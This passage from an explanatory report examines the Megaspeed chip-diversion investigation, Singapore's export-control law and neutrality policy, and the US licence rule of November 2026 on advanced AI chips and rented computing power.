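The ministry said its difficulty was partly due to "limited cooperation" from Supermicro. Police and prosecutors asked US authorities for help with the company on 7 July 2025. From September, police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. They received little help. Supermicro maintains that it cooperated, according to *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's (NASDAQ: SMCI) Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026). In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated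 with Supermicro, including a co-founder, in a separate smuggling case.

Four days after Singapore's statement, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published their own. Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents then inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed Huang, after which the Justice Department took charge of the criminal investigation.

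The two governments agree that the inspection took place in June 2025, that Huang was there, and that their investigations are still open. The investigations' different starting dates do not conflict, because Singapore says it acted on its own and did not know of the American one.

The US and Singapore describe the inspection differently. The US statement calls it an "enforcement action" that BIS carried out "in conjunction with" Singapore's officers. Singapore's home affairs ministry calls it a voluntary check by BIS, and says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed that day. Officers from both countries could have attended without having shared their earlier work.

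Singapore's complaint about a lack of help is more serious, and the United States did not answer it in its statement. Shanmugam had said publicly on 3 March 2025 that Singapore had asked the United States for information. Commerce was already investigating Megaspeed, but Singapore says it did not find out for almost four more months. The March request may have covered only the companies in the fraud case, and investigators often guard their evidence while a criminal inquiry is open. Even so, each government was investigating the same company without knowing what the other had found.

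### The Entity List

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, which names companies that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. Licence applications to supply them will probably be refused (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). Several of the six are Megaspeed affiliates. Another, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba and has business ties to Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

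BIS based the decision on a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. A listing therefore needs much less evidence than a criminal conviction, so this one does not contradict Singapore's finding that it could not prove an offence by Huang.

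Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it complies with US and local laws on shipping advanced technology, and that it conducted "lawful business", as reported in The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) describes a dispute within the US government over the delay. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said many departments had wanted the listing but the decision lay with Commerce. President Trump defended his commerce secretary as careful not to upset China. Outsiders can therefore infer little from the delay about the strength of the evidence.

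Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. Similar earlier listings had often carried a footnote extending the ban to goods made abroad with US technology, but this one did not. That could matter because Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan. BIS rejected his reading, and a Commerce official said existing rules already covered advanced chips wherever they were made.

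### The problem of proving where servers went

In both the Aperia and Megaspeed cases, Singapore's authorities can see what companies declared and what left for Malaysia, but they have little access to evidence about what happened next. Shanmugam said in March 2025, "we have no visibility beyond our borders". The evidence for a typical shipment would be spread across several countries.

| Stage | Useful evidence | Where it is |
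|---|---|---|
| Order | Statements about the end user, serial numbers | Buyer in Singapore, server maker in the United States |
| Transit | Customs declarations, freight papers | Singapore |
| Arrival | Import records, the servers themselves | Malaysia |
| Onward shipment, if any | Export and import records | Malaysia and the country of destination |

This probably explains why the Aperia case has reached court while the inquiry into Huang ended without charges. The Aperia charges concern the order, and investigators may be able to prove a resale from documents and bank records in Singapore. The suspicion about Megaspeed concerns what happened to the servers after they reached Malaysia. Proof that they were then moved elsewhere would not be enough, because prosecutors would also have to show dishonesty. A company that honestly declares Malaysia as the destination and later changes its plans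 has not made a false declaration.

Convictions in the Aperia case would establish that the executives lied to suppliers about who would use the servers, but not where the servers ended up. The servers could be running in Malaysia today.

The United States can demand records from Nvidia and Supermicro, which gives it some of the evidence that Singapore lacks. But it depends on other countries for inspections on their territory, and an inspection shows only which servers are present that day. A smuggler could move the servers afterwards or, if inspectors don't check serial numbers, show them different machines. The joint statement did not disclose what the agents found at Megaspeed. If servers did reach China, neither the United States nor Singapore could expect much help from the Chinese authorities, because China opposes the controls.

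Suspects are also hard to reach. Huang is now in China, and Singapore is still investigating six other people in connection with Megaspeed, none of whom has been in Singapore since February 2025. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the day after the listing that the investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore's courts still have jurisdiction over the company because it is incorporated there, but a fine is the only penalty they could impose on it for fraud under section 424B.

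## Singapore's export-control position and the US licence rule of November 2026

Singapore can prosecute a buyer who lies to a server maker, but sending an AI chip to China in breach of US rules is not in itself a crime in Singapore. The government enforces export controls agreed by many countries but not unilateral controls, which one country sets alone, and it considers the US chip rules unilateral. In November 2026 the United States responded to the risk of diversion by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore.

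### What Singapore's own law covers

The Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002 covers weapons, civilian goods with military uses, and the technology behind both. Traders need a permit to export these goods or, in many cases, to move them through Singapore. Brokers who arrange such deals from Singapore need a permit or registration. Singapore Customs enforces the Act, and violations, including false declarations, carry criminal penalties.

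Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that the list of controlled goods follows four international regimes, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025):

- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses.
- The Australia Group covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons.
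- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, drones and their parts.
- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material and equipment.

In each regime, a group of supplier countries agrees on a common list. Singapore also applies controls imposed by the UN Security Council. None of these bodies set the American performance limits for AI chips. Wassenaar would be the obvious place for them, but it works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block them.

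### The position of February 2025

Tan set out the policy on 18 February 2025 in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025). He said Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but expected companies to take them into account where they applied to their international business. If a company used deception to evade those controls, Singapore would investigate under its own laws. Customs would also help foreign investigators as far as the law allowed.

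In his prepared answer, Tan asked companies only to "take into account" foreign controls. Under questioning, he went further and said they were expected to "abide by" them, though neither phrase creates an offence.

One MP asked for guidelines to help companies comply. Tan replied that guidelines could not cover every control that any country might impose, but in April 2025 Singapore Customs sent traders a circular about the government's expectations. The legal position stayed the same, and a year later K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, wrote in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) that Singapore would "only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws".

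A trader in Singapore that sold H100 servers to a company in China and filed truthful papers would break US law, but Singapore might have nothing to charge it with. Such sales are probably rare, because a server maker that knew of the Chinese buyer would need a US licence to supply the servers. Someone usually has to lie about the end user, and Singapore can prosecute that lie if it is told there.

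### The argument over neutrality

Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan gave Parliament the fullest defence of this policy. He said that any of the world's roughly 200 countries could announce its own export controls. Singapore's trade is three times its GDP, and a small state that depends on trade needs rules that many countries share. He wanted to be able to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington". If Singapore enforced American chip controls, China could ask it to enforce Chinese controls on rare earths.

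The American rules have also kept changing. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the supply of advanced chips to about 150 countries, including Singapore. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China case by case, under a rule published in the Federal Register. If Singapore had copied each version into its own law, it would have had to rewrite that law repeatedly, and companies might have faced charges in Singapore for sales that the United States had since decided to consider.

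American critics see a gap in Singapore's law that smugglers can exploit. A shell company in Malaysia could lie to a server maker in California, bring the servers through Singapore with accurate papers and then send them from Malaysia to China. Nobody would have lied in Singapore, so its fraud law would not apply. They can also argue that Singapore benefits from American chips and from hosting the companies that trade in them, while the United States bears the security risk if the chips reach the Chinese military.

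Singapore could narrow the gap by putting advanced AI chips on its own control list, but it has chosen not to. It has acted without the Security Council before, restricting exports of electronics, computers and other goods to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That was its own response to an invasion rather than enforcement of another country's rules, and China matters far more to its trade than Russia does. Still, the precedent makes the lack of a legal obligation a weak argument by itself against controlling the chips.

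A permit requirement would have limited effect. Customs could prosecute anyone who moved chips without a permit, but it could not follow the chips into Malaysia.

### Pressure from Washington

The demand for licences dates from late January 2025, the week of the DeepSeek scare. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the White House in a letter for strict licensing for countries such as Singapore unless they cracked down on shipments to China.

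On 19 March 2026 American prosecutors announced the indictment of three people associated with Supermicro over the diversion of AI technology to China. When an MP in Singapore asked whether the case involved anyone there, Shanmugam replied that the United States had not approached the government with any information about Singapore companies or people. The indictment is not evidence of a Singapore connection, though his reply does not rule one out. The case added to the pressure for tighter controls, and that month members of Congress called for suspending export licences for advanced chips.

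The rule came out on 16 November 2026, during a scandal over Nvidia. Days earlier its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, described the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. President Trump was leaving that day for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping, and Reuters noted that he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings.

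The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with a role in writing the rule. Together with the dispute over the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed, this suggests that other departments were pushing Commerce towards tougher controls.

Moolenaar welcomed the rule and said it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

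### Licences for chips going to five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Singapore company needs a licence to pass its chips to another company there.

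The rule excludes chips going to companies that are based in the United States or have their ultimate parent there, provided the exporter reports the transactions. This exclusion covers a large part of Singapore's market. Tan said in February 2025 that most of the local industry's demand for advanced chips came from American cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google.

The licence requirement therefore falls on everyone else, including the state and Singaporean, European and Japanese companies. The chips for a successor to the ASPIRE 2B supercomputer would need a licence. Who owns the servers probably matters more than who owns the data centre. Two of the four winners in August 2026, Equinix and Digital Realty, are American, but their nationality should not exempt a Singaporean tenant that installs its own chips. An American cloud company could rent a hall from Keppel and still use the exclusion.

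The licence requirement depends on where chips go and who receives them. Servers billed to Singapore but delivered in Texas should not need a licence under this part of the rule, so most of the sales Nvidia used to bill to Singapore would fall outside it.

Singapore's standing has worsened in one respect. In 2025, Balakrishnan said it was "in good company" with about 150 countries under the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule formally repeals the earlier rule and puts Singapore on a list of five countries.

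### The control on rented computing

The rule also restricts what data centres anywhere in the world may do for Chinese customers. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer is in Singapore, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Before the rule, renting the same chips was generally allowed. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

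A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get a licence. Suppliers and data centres have to check who owns their customers. BIS will review applications case by case.

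The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of shopping sites and social media. That exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which has rented Nvidia chips in Norway. Using such chips to choose TikTok videos would probably be exempt, but using them to train a large language model would not.

The rule sets the limit at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832. Nvidia advertises twice that speed, but its figure assumes a shortcut that skips some of the calculations, and TPP excludes the resulting speedup.

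Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide 757 H100s to Chinese companies without passing the limit. The number is lower for newer chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the limit | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

At 10 kW each, 95 H100 servers draw just under 1 MW, about 5% of the power of a 20 MW data centre like those in Singapore's pilot call. The limit is still enough for small companies and research groups, but a Chinese company training a leading model would need far more servers.

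The limit also applies to "linked data centres", which share work and data over a network as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators therefore cannot avoid it simply by spreading a customer over several buildings. A company that ran sites in Singapore and Johor as one system would have to count them together towards the limit. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

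### Deadlines and penalties

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the size of the TPP limit and the method of adding up sites to be key issues for the industry. It also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable".

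Data centres that already provided more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The threatened penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". The United States can stop an operator from getting new chips, though it cannot easily switch off those already in Malaysia or Norway.

BIS also warns governments that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Singapore's policy of leaving enforcement to others could therefore harm its whole economy if Washington decided that this amounted to tolerating evasion.

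### Singapore's request for "trusted access"

Singapore did not publicly attack the rule. On 17 November its digital and trade ministries said they were discussing it with affected companies and US officials, including how to secure "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, the same day, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements.

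Prime Minister Lawrence Wong thought Singapore could manage the effect on transshipment and was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centres, according to Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Few of the chips sold through Singapore are delivered there, so the country could lose much of the trade in chips bound for other places without losing any computing power of its own.

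Reports soon suggested that Nvidia had halted server shipments to Singapore. Asked about them on 27 November, Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and trade minister, said, "We have not confirmed it." Suppliers could plausibly pause shipments while they applied for licences and set up their reporting. A complete halt would go further than the rule requires, because American companies can still receive chips without a licence.

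### A mechanism for American enforcement

On 24 November, the day after the US blacklisted Megaspeed, Prime Minister Wong said Singapore was working with the US on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He repeated that Singapore does not enforce US export controls, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026).

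His statement does not change the legal position of February 2025. The offer of help is also partly old, since Tan had already promised to cooperate with foreign investigators and American agents had inspected Megaspeed's site in June 2025. A standing arrangement in place of help with individual cases would be new. It would also make Singapore more openly a partner in the American controls, which is harder to reconcile with saying the same thing in Beijing and Washington.

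The mechanism's value to the United States will depend on details that the governments have not published, such as whether American agents could inspect a data centre whose owner objected. Singapore described the Megaspeed inspection as voluntary, and giving foreign agents a right of entry would be a much bigger step. The new rule may make that step unnecessary. BIS could make inspections a condition of a licence, so that an owner who refused would get no more chips, and Singapore would only have to let the agents in.

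The two countries would also have to share information with each other. Wong said Singapore had asked the United States for help with its own investigations and that "not all of it was forthcoming". Licensing could help Singapore's police because buyers will have to make more statements about who will use their chips, and a dishonest statement could support a fraud charge.

The American response has been friendly so far. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said Washington wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". He added that knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question, because someone on the other side of the world may be using it (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). So Singapore's data centres may have to account for their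 customers as well as their hardware.

Helberg promised that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology. But he works for the State Department, and the Commerce Department issues the licences. Neither the US nor the Singapore government had yet said what a Singapore company must do to qualify as trustworthy.
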